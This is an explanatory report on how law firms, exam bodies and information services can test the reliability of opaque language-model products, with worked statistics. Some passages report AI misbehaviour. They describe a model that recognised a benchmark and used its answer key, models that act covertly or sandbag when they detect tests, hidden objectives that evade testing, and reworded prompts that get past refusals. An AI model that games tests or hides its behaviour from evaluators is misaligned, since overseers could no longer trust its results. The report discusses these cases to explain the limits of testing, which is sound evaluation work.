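# What can be verified about opaque AI systems used in law, education and information services

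## Why a model's outputs cannot be traced to causes, and what stays visible

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large collection of writing, that produces text one small piece at a time. Law firms use products based on these models to draft arguments and search case law. Schools and exam bodies use them, or are considering them, for tutoring and marking, and information services use them to answer readers' questions. The developer is the company that trains the model, the vendor is the company that sells a product based on it, and the deployer is the institution that uses the product. One company can be both developer and vendor.

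These systems are opaque because nobody, including the developer, can reliably trace a particular output to the internal steps that caused it. This makes it hard for an institution to account to a judge or an exam candidate for what it issues. The institution can still check some things, depending on which parts of the process leave a readable record. For example, it can measure how often the product is wrong on the institution's own kind of work, or check whether a given citation is real.

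### From a request to a paragraph

Developers train a model before customers use it. They start with a network of simple calculating units, arranged in layers, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. An algorithm runs text through the network, compares the network's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Developers usually then train the model further on narrower material, which is called fine-tuning. People design this procedure, but nobody sets the weights by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

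Suppose a trainee solicitor asks a legal research product for a paragraph, with authorities, on whether a landlord may keep the deposit of a tenant who left early. The product first adds the vendor's standing instructions, which the trainee normally never sees, such as to write formally and cite only the documents supplied. It then searches a collection of judgments and statutes and adds the best matches, perhaps six passages, to the question. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives all this text as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A paragraph of 150 words takes about two hundred rounds. If the model at some point gives one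 case name a probability of 40 per cent and another 35 per cent, which case the paragraph discusses is decided largely by chance, and the rest of the text builds on that choice.

Williamson points out in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, the regulator of qualifications in England, that those probabilities measure how likely a token is to come next, not how likely the resulting statement is to be true. A firm that stored every one of them would still have no confidence score for the law in the paragraph. Williamson adds that rerunning a request may not reproduce the answer, because the same prompt can give different outputs even with the randomness setting at zero, and providers may update a model without announcing it.

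| Step | Record that can exist | Who normally holds it | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The texts and the training procedure | Developer | What the weights came to encode |
| Instructions and question | The full wording | Vendor; the deployer has the question | Which words made a difference |
| Retrieval | Search terms, documents found, their order | Vendor, sometimes the deployer | Whether the answer depended on them |
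| Generation | Model version, settings, probabilities, output | Developer and vendor; the deployer has the output | Why the model gave those probabilities |

The product's design and contract terms determine whether these records are kept, for how long, and whether the deployer may see them. A developer can also record the model's internal calculation by saving every intermediate number. Barez and colleagues observe that the internal states of a network, unlike those of a brain, are readily available for inspection. The term "black box" is therefore a little misleading, because engineers can inspect a model's internals but can't interpret most of what they find.

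In a paper Ofqual published on 14 January 2026, Williamson writes that current models are black boxes and that even experts, including the people who design them, find it "difficult" to explain how a particular output came about. An Ofqual blog post from the same day makes the same point about exam marks (Ofqual, 2026). "Difficult" seems about right, rather than "impossible", because researchers can now partly explain some outputs of some models.

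### Three meanings of "why did it write that?"

Suppose the trainee's paragraph cites a case that the supervising partner has never heard of, and the partner asks why the product wrote it. The partner could be asking which training texts shaped the answer, whether one of the six passages or a phrase in the instructions led the product to cite the case, or what calculation led from the input to the case's name.

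People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. For example, when a product shows a retrieved passage beside a sentence, this establishes that the passage was in the input, but not that the sentence depended on it, and it gives no information about training.

#### The training texts

In principle the experiment is simple: take one text out of the training collection, train the model again from scratch, and see whether the output changes. Doing this for every text would take one full training run per text, which nobody can afford for a large model. Researchers therefore estimate the result with what they call influence functions. For a training text z and an output q, the estimate is

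influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient, ∇L(z), measures how the loss on z changes when each weight changes slightly, and H describes how the average loss over the whole training collection curves around the final weights. The product of the formula's three factors estimates how much worse the model would predict q if z had counted slightly less in training. H has one row and one column for each weight in the model. For a model with 8 billion weights that is 64 billion billion entries, so every practical method replaces H with a cruder approximation. The formula also assumes that training stopped at a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens in practice.

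Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a controlled test of whether the estimates identify the right texts. They chose a property, either a grammatical pattern or a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained one model with the sentences that carried the property and one without, to confirm that the model had learned it from those sentences. Then they ranked the training sentences with three versions of the method. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always carry the property, and the share that did varied with the property tested, the size of the model and the version of the method.

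Their models were small and of the same type as GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The results they cite for larger models are less encouraging. Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested models of 7 and 35 billion weights, and found documents that supported a fact among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that their influence method was worse than a standard keyword search at finding texts that state a fact. The methods may not be to blame, because a model can learn a fact from indirect evidence rather than from the text that states it. Whether or not the methods are at fault, they do not reliably give a lawyer the source of a sentence.

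In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust a model to make an output it has generated more or less likely, then check which training texts it predicts differently. Their method beat earlier ones on measures of influence, but they still call the underlying question "a fundamental open problem".

Literal matching is a more modest alternative. Barez and colleagues describe OLMoTrace, a tool that searches trillions of tokens of training text for word sequences identical to those in an output. A match proves that the words were in the training text, but it does not show how the model combined material from several places, and a legal paragraph consists mostly of such combined material.

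*DataDignity* (2026) presents a tool that ranks documents by how likely they are to be the source of an answer. It cautions that a high rank is evidence that a document supports the answer, "not a definitive causal claim", and that the tool is meant to help human reviewers, not to assign legal responsibility automatically. Attribution also takes a lot of computing time. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports about 2,400 hours of processor time, on the specialised chips that run these models, for its main set of attribution runs.

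#### The parts of the input

The firm deploying the model can, without anybody's help, delete the third retrieved passage, resubmit the request and see whether the strange case disappears. Because answers vary by chance, one rerun proves little. If the case appears in nine out of ten answers with the passage and in none out of ten without it, the passage influenced the answers.

Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes the family of methods this belongs to. Researchers delete, mask or replace pieces of the input, measure how the output changes, and present the result as highlighted words. Sun calls explanations of a model in general "simplified and potentially imprecise approximations". One reason is that a word's effect can depend on other words. In Sun's example of a fact-checking task, the name "Rodney" matters because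 it occurs in both the claim and the evidence, and scoring each word separately misses that link. Testing combinations instead of single pieces quickly becomes impractical, since six passages make 64 possible versions of the input and twenty make more than a million.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, avoid the reruns by training a second, much smaller model on many prompts and answers collected from the original, to which they have no inside access. The smaller model estimates which sentences of a prompt influenced a chosen sentence of the answer, and once trained, it needs no further queries to the original. Rezaee and colleagues describe these estimates as observational, not causal, meaning that they reflect correlations. The training is also specific to one model, so after an unannounced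 update the estimates could describe a model that the vendor has already replaced.

Highlighting has a more basic weakness. According to Barez and colleagues, different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and some turned out to be insensitive to the model's weights. A highlight that looks much the same whatever the weights are can hardly be a description of what the model did. (Asking the product to explain itself is a separate matter, since the reply is one more output of the same process.)

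#### The calculation in between

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the calculation itself. In a typical experiment, researchers run a model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy the value of one internal component from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes. If it does, the component has a causal role. This is stronger evidence than a highlight because the researchers have intervened in the mechanism.

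*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) explains why nobody can do this for every component. Each component needs its own run, and because the effects of components do not add up neatly, a complete account would have to test every combination. That takes 2ⁿ runs for n components, which is a 31-digit number for only a hundred components.

Their own method learns to rank a model's components by how much a given behaviour depends on each one. It leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard comparison of such methods, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The comparison covers models with up to 8 billion weights and tasks such as addition and multiple-choice questions. In a further experiment, they used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fine-tuned to refuse certain requests. Resetting 1 per cent of its weights to their values before fine-tuning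 removed the refusals and left its other abilities in place.

This success shows that researchers can locate a broad habit inside a model. The partner has a much narrower question about why the model wrote a particular case name in a particular paragraph. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for tracing such pathways explain the choice of a single token, while behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is still hard to summarise. An analysis may find one genuine pathway and miss others that contributed. Researchers often study a simplified stand-in, which can contain mechanisms that the original model lacks. Training one type of stand-in for a model of 9 billion weights can take thousands of processor-hours, and Barez and colleagues consider the largest models out of reach for now. Results also generalise poorly, since an intervention that works on one model and task may fail on another.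 Even if a vendor paid for a full investigation of last month's error, the findings might not hold for the next error or the next version of the product.

### What nobody knows and what the vendor keeps back

Rezaee and colleagues note that most high-performing models are available only through closed interfaces, and that even in open models, scale and complexity obscure how outputs arise. Institutions would do well to treat these two obstacles separately. A rough test is whether the vendor could answer a question if a court ordered it to. The vendor could produce its standing instructions, the documents that the search returned and the version of the model that ran on a given day, but because nobody knows why the model produced one case name rather than another, it could not supply that explanation.

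Contract terms, disclosure rules and auditors with sufficient access can uncover what a vendor keeps secret, but not what nobody knows about how a model produces its outputs. A deployer who negotiates for "an explanation of each output" will probably receive something that only looks like one. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and accept "the model is a black box", which is true, as an answer to a question about records, such as which version was running in March.

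Some questions involve both obstacles. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that crediting creators for every use of their work would require open training collections, which developers could in principle provide. Even then, it would be hard to work out how much each text influenced a given answer. Developers can also publish a model's weights while keeping parts of its training secret. Barez and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and which are unusually hard to fine-tune. OpenAI has not fully disclosed how it trained them.

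This ignorance is not inevitable. Williamson notes that experts can fully interpret an older kind of marking engine, which calculates a mark from features its designers chose. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make language models easier to interpret too. Their company, Guide Labs, trained a model called Steerling-8B to route its predictions through a library of more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand, so that a user can trace a group of tokens to parts of the input, to concepts and to training data. By the company's own measurements, it comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which were trained with between 2 and 16 times as much computing power. This is good evidence that developers could build more interpretable models, but weaker evidence about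 the largest commercial ones, which the comparison did not include. The partner would also still have to check that the case exists, even after tracing the output to the concept "tenancy law".

Not knowing how a model works mainly makes its behavior harder to predict. Williamson cites Vafa and colleagues (2024), who studied a model that could find routes through New York City. Its performance dropped substantially when the researchers introduced detours, because it had been able to succeed at the original task without an accurate map of the streets. Similarly, a legal product that has given good answers may still fail on a slightly different request, and only further testing can reduce that uncertainty.

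Anyone with access to the law reports can check whether the case cited in the trainee's paragraph exists, whether the court held what the paragraph attributes to it, and whether a later court overruled it. These checks do not require the model's weights, its training texts or the vendor's cooperation. They would still be necessary even if someone could fully explain why the model wrote the citation, because a model can copy accurately from a retrieved judgment that is no longer good law.

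## Turning a reliability claim into one that tests can settle

Looking up one cited case takes a few minutes, but vendors and managers usually make broader claims about a system, such as that it is accurate, marks fairly or never makes things up. Tests can settle only some of these claims, and it is often hard to tell which from the wording. It helps to sort claims by the evidence that would settle them.

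| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One output | This case exists | Looking it up |
| Rate | Under 2% of answers on this task are wrong | Checking a random sample of answers |
| Comparison | It makes fewer errors than our trainees | Giving both the same tasks, with checkers who do not know whose work they are reading |
| Invariance | A changed name does not change the mark | Marking the same scripts under different names, which gives a bound on how often the mark changes |
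| Presence of an ability | It can read handwriting | A clear success that the model could not have reached by a shortcut |
| Absence | It never invents a case; it has no hidden aim | One counterexample refutes it, but no number of clean tests proves it |
| Cause | This essay got a low mark because its argument was thin | Changing the input gives part of the answer; nobody can yet give all of it |

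Developers' own documents mix these kinds of claim. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, collected 56 safety claims from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (the developers' published accounts of how each model behaves and how it did in tests). They judged that an outsider could test only 29 of the claims by sending the model prompts. Most of the others concerned something inside the system, or a test procedure that outsiders cannot repeat. They then took 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a standard collection of unsafe requests, and found that these were relevant to only 17 of the 29. So when a vendor backs a claim with a benchmark score, a buyer should ask which of the benchmark's questions the model would have answered differently if the claim were false.

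A success on a test can mislead even when the claim is only that a model has some ability, which looks like the easiest kind of claim to settle. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and inferred from the odd form of the questions which test it was. It then found the answer key and used it. A correct answer reached that way does not show that the model can find such answers by research.

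Claims about causes are harder. Suppose an automated marker gives lower marks to pupils at one school. Perhaps their essays are weaker, or perhaps the model marks down a regional turn of phrase. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, express the difficulty in a formula:

p(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o)

Let o be everything the exam body observes, z the hidden cause, and q a theory of how they are connected. Without further assumptions, every choice of q fits the observations p(o) equally well, so another ten thousand marks of the same kind would not help to choose between them. The exam body might get more useful evidence by putting the regional phrases into standard English, leaving the argument unchanged and having the model mark the essays again. This replaces the question about cause with one about invariance, namely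 whether the marks stay the same when only the phrasing changes. Answering that question is often the best an exam body can do.

Mukundan and colleagues also warn against reading too much into an accurate prediction. A test score may predict university results well, but a low score does not show that a pupil has little capacity to learn. A pupil at a badly resourced school may score low partly because they had no chance to learn the material.

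### Why outside testing cannot prove absence

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, are mainly concerned with laws on the most advanced models, such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. They argue that these laws presume evidence that nobody can currently supply, for instance that a model has no hidden objectives. Their central argument takes them one sentence, but it has several steps:

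1. A behavioural test records what a model outputs under the conditions of the test.
2. Some claims are about a property inside the model, such as an aim that it pursues only in certain circumstances.
3. A model could have such a property and not show it during tests.
4. That model would leave the same test record as a model that never had the property.
5. A record that would look the same either way cannot show which of the two models was tested.

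The conclusion is that no amount of behavioural testing can establish the property's absence.

The third step is the one open to factual dispute, and the evidence for it is fairly good. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic research that found internal signs of test recognition on about 26 per cent of the problems in one coding benchmark, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations. Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that a model acted covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test.

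Mahran (2026) proves a general version of the argument in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. A model that can tell two inputs apart can always answer as if it could not, but a model that lacks this ability cannot fake it. Suppose an exam body wants to know whether a marking model can infer a candidate's sex from a typed essay. If the model guesses right far more often than chance, it can, but guesses at chance level would not show that it can't.

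A clean test record still has some value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a buyer starts out 90 per cent confident that a model lacks some bad property. The buyer gives an 8 per cent chance that the model has the property and would show it in tests, and a 2 per cent chance that it has the property and would hide it. A clean record from thorough tests rules out the 8 per cent case, and confidence that the property is absent rises to 0.90/0.92, or about 98 per cent. More tests would not raise it further, because the model would pass them in both remaining cases, so the odds of absence against hiding stay at 45 to 1. The 98 per cent therefore depends on the buyer's initial guess of 2 per cent, which did not come from testing.

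Google DeepMind faced this objection when it argued from test results that a model lacked the awareness and stealth needed to scheme against its developer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that the model might have underperformed on purpose. The results therefore showed only the least the model could do, and the company's case assumed that the model lacked these abilities, which is what it was meant to demonstrate.

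Seth and Sankarapu do not dismiss behavioural testing. They sort claims as follows:

| Type of claim | Behavioural evidence | Evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on bias or robustness | Sufficient | Not needed |
| Presence of a capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| Absence of a hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| Absence of deception | Insufficient | Needed |

They consider the study of models' internals needed, but too immature to close the gap by itself. "Sufficient" is stronger than their text, which says that where the consequences are moderate, behavioural evidence is "often adequate" for narrow capability limits, demographic bias and specified kinds of robustness.

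The argument does not obviously permit this concession. A limit on a capability is a claim that something is absent, and a marking model could in principle treat all names alike during a bias test but not when marking the summer exams. The upper rows of the table seem to differ from the lower ones in how plausible it is that a model would hide the property, and in how much harm would follow if it did. Seth and Sankarapu make a similar point about aviation, where regulators accept test evidence partly because engineers know how aircraft fail and physics limits what an aircraft can do. They would revise their view if, over two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives using behavioural tests alone.

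### When a bound on a rate is enough

A law firm whose lawyers look up every citation before filing can work with a bound on how often an AI product invents cases, rather than a claim that it never does. The firm can use that bound to estimate how much correcting to expect and to decide whether the product is worth buying. An exam body can likewise work with a bound on how often, and by how much, changing a name changes a mark.

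The argument that a model could hide its usual behavior during tests is weaker here, because these institutions can check real work. If a firm picks a random sample of last month's answers, the product cannot have behaved specially for the sample, because the firm chose it after the product had answered. Before buying, the firm can test the product on old requests from its own files, in its trainees' original wording. Mahran's framework supports this, because a model that cannot tell a test request from a live one must treat the two alike. Tidy questions from a vendor's demonstration don't offer this protection, because the model might be able to tell them from live requests.

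Vishwarupe and colleagues show how misleading a measured rate can be when tests differ from real use. In their example, a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of tests and passes because the limit is 10 per cent. If being tested suppresses the misbehaviour by 20 percentage points, the true rate in use is 25 per cent, far over the limit. Such a gap can arise even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. They cite the UK AI Security Institute, which found a difference of 24 points on its scale for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts. A trainee who types "I think the landlord can keep the deposit" may get worse answers than one who asks whether the landlord can keep it.

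Some absence claims can be reworded as rate claims. For example, a firm may worry that a vendor built its research product to favour the vendor's own textbooks. Nobody can show from outside that the product wasn't built this way, but the firm can count how often it recommends those books and compare this with what the firm's librarian would recommend.

For other claims, a bound on the failure rate is too weak. A school wants a tutoring product never to encourage self-harm, and a rate below 1 per cent would still allow up to a hundred such replies in ten thousand conversations. Moshood and colleagues found that both of their models refused more than 95 per cent of the original unsafe requests. But when they sent each model 1,836 reworded versions, they confirmed 19 cases in which a model complied with a reworded request after refusing the original. When they found no such case for a claim,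 they reported "no counterexample observed" rather than "verified", and a school could use the same wording. It would still need safeguards that don't depend on the model, such as alerts to staff.

To check whether a product passes confidential client documents to another company, the firm needs records or an auditor. Prompting the model is the wrong test because the answer depends on the vendor's systems and contracts.

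### Rewriting "hallucination-free"

LexisNexis launched its research product Lexis+ AI in 2023 and promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". In *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, Serena Wellen, a vice president of the company, said that "our promise is not perfection". The promise covered citations linked to a source document, and users were to check any citation without a link.

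Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked the product for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It named a real case that another judge had decided. On the narrowest reading, the promise held because the case exists. Magesh and colleagues point out that on this reading a product could answer every query with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling on school segregation, and still count as hallucination-free. When their study appeared, the company's chief product officer repeated the promise to Legal Dive, a trade publication, and explained that "linked" means the user can open the reference through a hyperlink.

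Hardly any wrong answer seems to count against the promise, which did not cover a false statement with a working link or an invented case without a link. The narrow claim, that every link opens a real document, is testable and may well be true, but a buyer could easily have taken the promise to mean more. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* reports that at least one American lawyer quoted it to explain a faulty filing and was fined $3,500. LexisNexis has since changed "Hallucination-Free" in the article's title to "Trustworthy". LLRX welcomes the vendors' general move towards promising only to reduce hallucinations. The new wording is more modest but no easier to test, because "trustworthy" has no agreed measure and "reduce" needs a baseline.

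Adding a number does not by itself make a reliability claim testable. Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises hospital notes, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. Confirming that would take a definition of "severe" and roughly 300,000 checked summaries without one severe error. The Texas Attorney General alleged that the figure was inaccurate (Troutman, 2024), and the company settled while denying any violation. The settlement requires the company to say what any such metric means and how it calculated it (Orrick, *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement*, 2024).

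Seth and Sankarapu propose a form for testable claims: the model "reliably Φ in context C", where Φ is something that an independent checker can decide on cases the checker controls. "Reliably" still needs a number. For the firm with the tenancy question, the claim might read:

> When the firm's trainee solicitors ask the product (version 4.2, default settings) for a research note on residential tenancy law in England, it answers at least 90 per cent of requests, and fewer than 2 per cent of its notes contain a material error. A material error is either a statement of law that was wrong on the date of the note and could change what the client does, or a citation to an authority that does not exist or does not support the statement it is cited for. Two solicitors, working separately, judge a random sample of the notes from 11 January to 26 March 2027.

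Each detail closes off an excuse that a vendor could otherwise make after a bad result.

| Detail | Excuse if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Task | The product was never meant for that sort of question |
| Users | An experienced lawyer would have asked differently |
| Unit of error | The case was real, so it was not a hallucination |
| Threshold | Errors are rare |
| Version and settings | The latest release has fixed that |
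| Dates | The law has changed since |
| Judges | That is a matter of opinion |

Choosing what to count as an error needs the most care. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes counting errors in "consequential" legal claims, meaning those whose truth could change what a user does, such as a claim about a deadline or a right. In its example, someone who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. The limit is 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so "yes" is wrong, but that answer can cite a real rule on appeal deadlines and pass a check that tests only whether the citation exists.

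It also matters whether the firm counts statements or whole notes. If 1 per cent of statements are wrong and a note contains ten of them, about 10 per cent of notes contain an error, assuming errors are independent. A vendor could truthfully quote the lower figure. The minimum share of answered requests is needed because a product that refused every request would make no errors.

The claim specifies human judges because automated ones can be badly wrong. In the study by Moshood and colleagues, a majority vote of three automated judges flagged 312 apparent failures, but the human reviewers confirmed only 19 of them.

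The right threshold depends on how the notes are used. A firm that checks every citation might tolerate 5 per cent, while 2 per cent could be far too many if nobody at the firm read the notes before they went to clients. Seth and Sankarapu want someone independent of the provider to set minimum thresholds before testing starts, and they want the tester to publish the result even if the model fails. A firm can do much the same by writing the sentence into its purchase contract before the trial begins.

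## Measuring an error rate on the institution's own work

The firm can check the claim that fewer than 2 per cent of tenancy notes contain a material error. To do so, qualified people must spend many hours collecting questions, grading answers and working out what they can conclude from the number of mistakes. A partner might reasonably ask whether the firm could use a published ranking of models instead.

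### Why a public ranking is a poor substitute

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes such a ranking, the Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes how Epoch also tried six of the ranked models on tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index, but on Epoch's work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. Neither met the standard on any task.

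Epoch ran an earlier round in October 2026 with 11 tasks, from designing graphics to researching data centres. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had about the same context as a new employee and attempted each task once, without help. With so few tasks, luck can shift an average by several points, so a rerun of the November test might well give a different gap. But a buyer who relied on the index would have had no reason to expect any gap.

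*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives some reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work. Benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically for the test. An overall score also hides differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software. A law firm that handles tenancy cases can learn even less from these scores, since neither measures performance on tenancy law.

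A benchmark in the right subject is more useful, though mainly for choosing which products to try. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, without internet access, on 1,042 questions. The best model scored 0.905 out of 1 on multiple-choice questions, but none scored above 0.45 for factual correctness when they had to write their answers out. The two scores measure different things, so the gap doesn't mean that the share of right answers halved. The models ranked almost the same in both formats (a rank correlation of 0.94), so the multiple-choice test was useful for comparing models but unreliable for judging how good any of them was.

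### Drawing up the test and grading it

The firm has already defined its task in the tenancy claim. It should now draw perhaps 200 questions at random from its records of past requests and keep the original wording, including spelling mistakes. The records should include requests that a trainee abandoned or took to a colleague, because those may be the hard ones. If the firm has to remove client details, it should leave the legal facts unchanged.

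Next, lawyers write a reference answer to each question before anyone sees the product's output, because reading a fluent wrong answer first may make it harder to write the right one. The reference answers also need checking. Manrique and colleagues received 1,084 questions from law students and their own legal team. Reviewers dropped 42 and edited 93 per cent of the rest at least once. A firm should expect its first drafts to need similar work. It should also note on each answer the date of the law it states and any point on which two views are defensible.

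The firm also has to settle the grading rules before the run, since afterwards people will be tempted to adjust them to the result. One approach is to split each answer into separate points. A rubric in *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025) has 22 criteria for one copyright question about who owns a musician's recordings, including that the musician was an independent contractor and that the copyright first belonged to the musician. This leaves less to the grader's general impression, but the firm still has to decide which missed points are material.

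The rules must also cover cited authorities. In *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, Liao (2026) asked four models to reason step by step through 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's bar examination. In criminal law, depending on the model, 24.0 to 42.4 per cent of responses had the right answer but didn't cite the governing provision. Some of these cited nothing, and others cited a different provision, which Liao's strict matching may have counted as a miss even when it was relevant. A firm that graded only conclusions would pass all of these responses. Under the tenancy claim, a citation that doesn't support its statement is an error, and the firm should decide in advance whether a missing citation is one too.

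The firm then runs every question once, with the settings that trainees will use, and saves each answer with the date and product version. One run per question is enough to estimate the average error rate, but not how much the answers vary between runs. Someone who isn't grading removes the product's layout from the answers and mixes them with trainees' notes on the same questions, so that the graders don't know whose work they are reading. Two solicitors grade every note independently.

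Suppose the two solicitors each find errors in 12 of the product's 200 notes, and 8 of those notes are the same. They agree on 192 notes, or 96 per cent, but two people who each flagged 6 per cent of notes at random would agree on about 89 per cent, because most notes would get no flag from either. Agreement on the flagged notes is more informative. Of the 16 notes that at least one solicitor flagged, both flagged only 8. If a third solicitor upholds 4 of the 8 disputed flags, the count is 12 errors, or 6 per cent. The firm should also publish the range, from 4 per cent if every disputed note is sound to 8 per cent if every one is wrong. If the disputes come from a vague rule, it is better to rewrite the rule and regrade all the notes than to correct only the disputed grades.

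At twenty minutes a note, the two graders need about 130 hours for the product's notes alone. Reference answers could easily take another 130 hours.

### Counting statements or whole answers

A measured error rate can depend heavily on the unit being assessed. In Epoch's results, GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 per cent of the standard on average but completed none of the tasks acceptably. For legal research, the claim-level error rate is the share of statements that are wrong, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers containing at least one wrong statement.

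*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) measured both in eight retrieval-augmented systems, which paired each of two search methods with each of four models. BM25 finds passages that share words with the question, and E5 finds passages with a similar meaning. The models were GPT-4, GPT-5 and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x7B, none of which is recent. The systems answered 149 questions in English on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 in French on Luxembourg's civil code. The study counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or did not support it, so some of those claims may be true.

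| System and law | Claims per answer | Claim-level rate | Answer-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5, GDPR | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| E5 + GPT-4, GDPR | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% |
| E5 + Llama-3.1-8B, GDPR | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% |
| BM25 + GPT-5, civil code | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |

In the first two rows, the systems have the same answer-level rate, but the GPT-5 system's claim-level rate is half the other's. Its answers were more than twice as long, so each had more chances to contain an error. A lawyer who relies on whole answers would find a problem in one in five from either system.

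If each claim had a 1.5 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in 17.9 claims would be

1 − 0.985^17.9 ≈ 0.24

or 24 per cent. The observed figure is lower, mainly because errors cluster. Das and colleagues also list how many answers had one hallucinated claim, how many had two, and so on. For this system the list adds up to 51 hallucinated claims in only 30 answers, and half of those 30 had more than one. Answers also varied a lot in length, which lowers the figure a little further, since a very short answer has little room for error.

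The errors cluster more strongly than the gap between 24 and 20 per cent suggests. The 1.5 per cent appears to be an average of the rates for each answer, so a three-claim answer counts as much as a forty-claim one. Dividing all 51 hallucinated claims by the total number of claims gives about 1.9 per cent. At that rate, independent errors would have affected about 29 per cent of answers, or 43 answers rather than the 30 observed. A reviewer who finds one mistake in a note therefore has good reason to read the rest more carefully.

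The answer-level rate matters more for the firm's decision, because a client receives a whole note. The claim-level rate helps estimate how much correction each note will need. A report that gives either rate should also give the average number of claims per answer, because readers need it to compare a terse product with a wordy one.

### What a sample can prove

The firm's 12 errors in 200 notes give a rate of 6 per cent, but another 200 notes would probably have given a slightly different number. A confidence interval shows the range of true rates that are compatible with the sample. For error rates, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

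(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of notes, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With p = 0.06 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 3.5 to 10.2 per cent. Many spreadsheets use a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which works badly when errors are rare. If a sample contains no errors, this formula gives an interval from zero to zero, which wrongly implies that the product's error rate is certain to be zero.

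A firm that finds no errors in a sample of 300 notes still can't rule out an error rate near 1 per cent. If the true rate is r, the chance of drawing 300 notes without an error is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when r is about 1 per cent. For any sample without errors, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of notes. The figure of 300,000 summaries for Pieces Technologies came from this rule.

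The firm's limit was 2 per cent. Twelve errors in 200 settles the matter, since even the bottom of the interval is above the limit. Four errors would settle nothing: the rate would be exactly 2 per cent and the interval would run from 0.8 to 5.0 per cent. Before the run, then, the firm has to decide who bears the doubt. If the vendor must prove that the rate is below 2 per cent, a small sample will reject many good products:

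| Notes graded | Most errors allowed | Chance that a product with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 22% |
| 315 | 2 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 79% |

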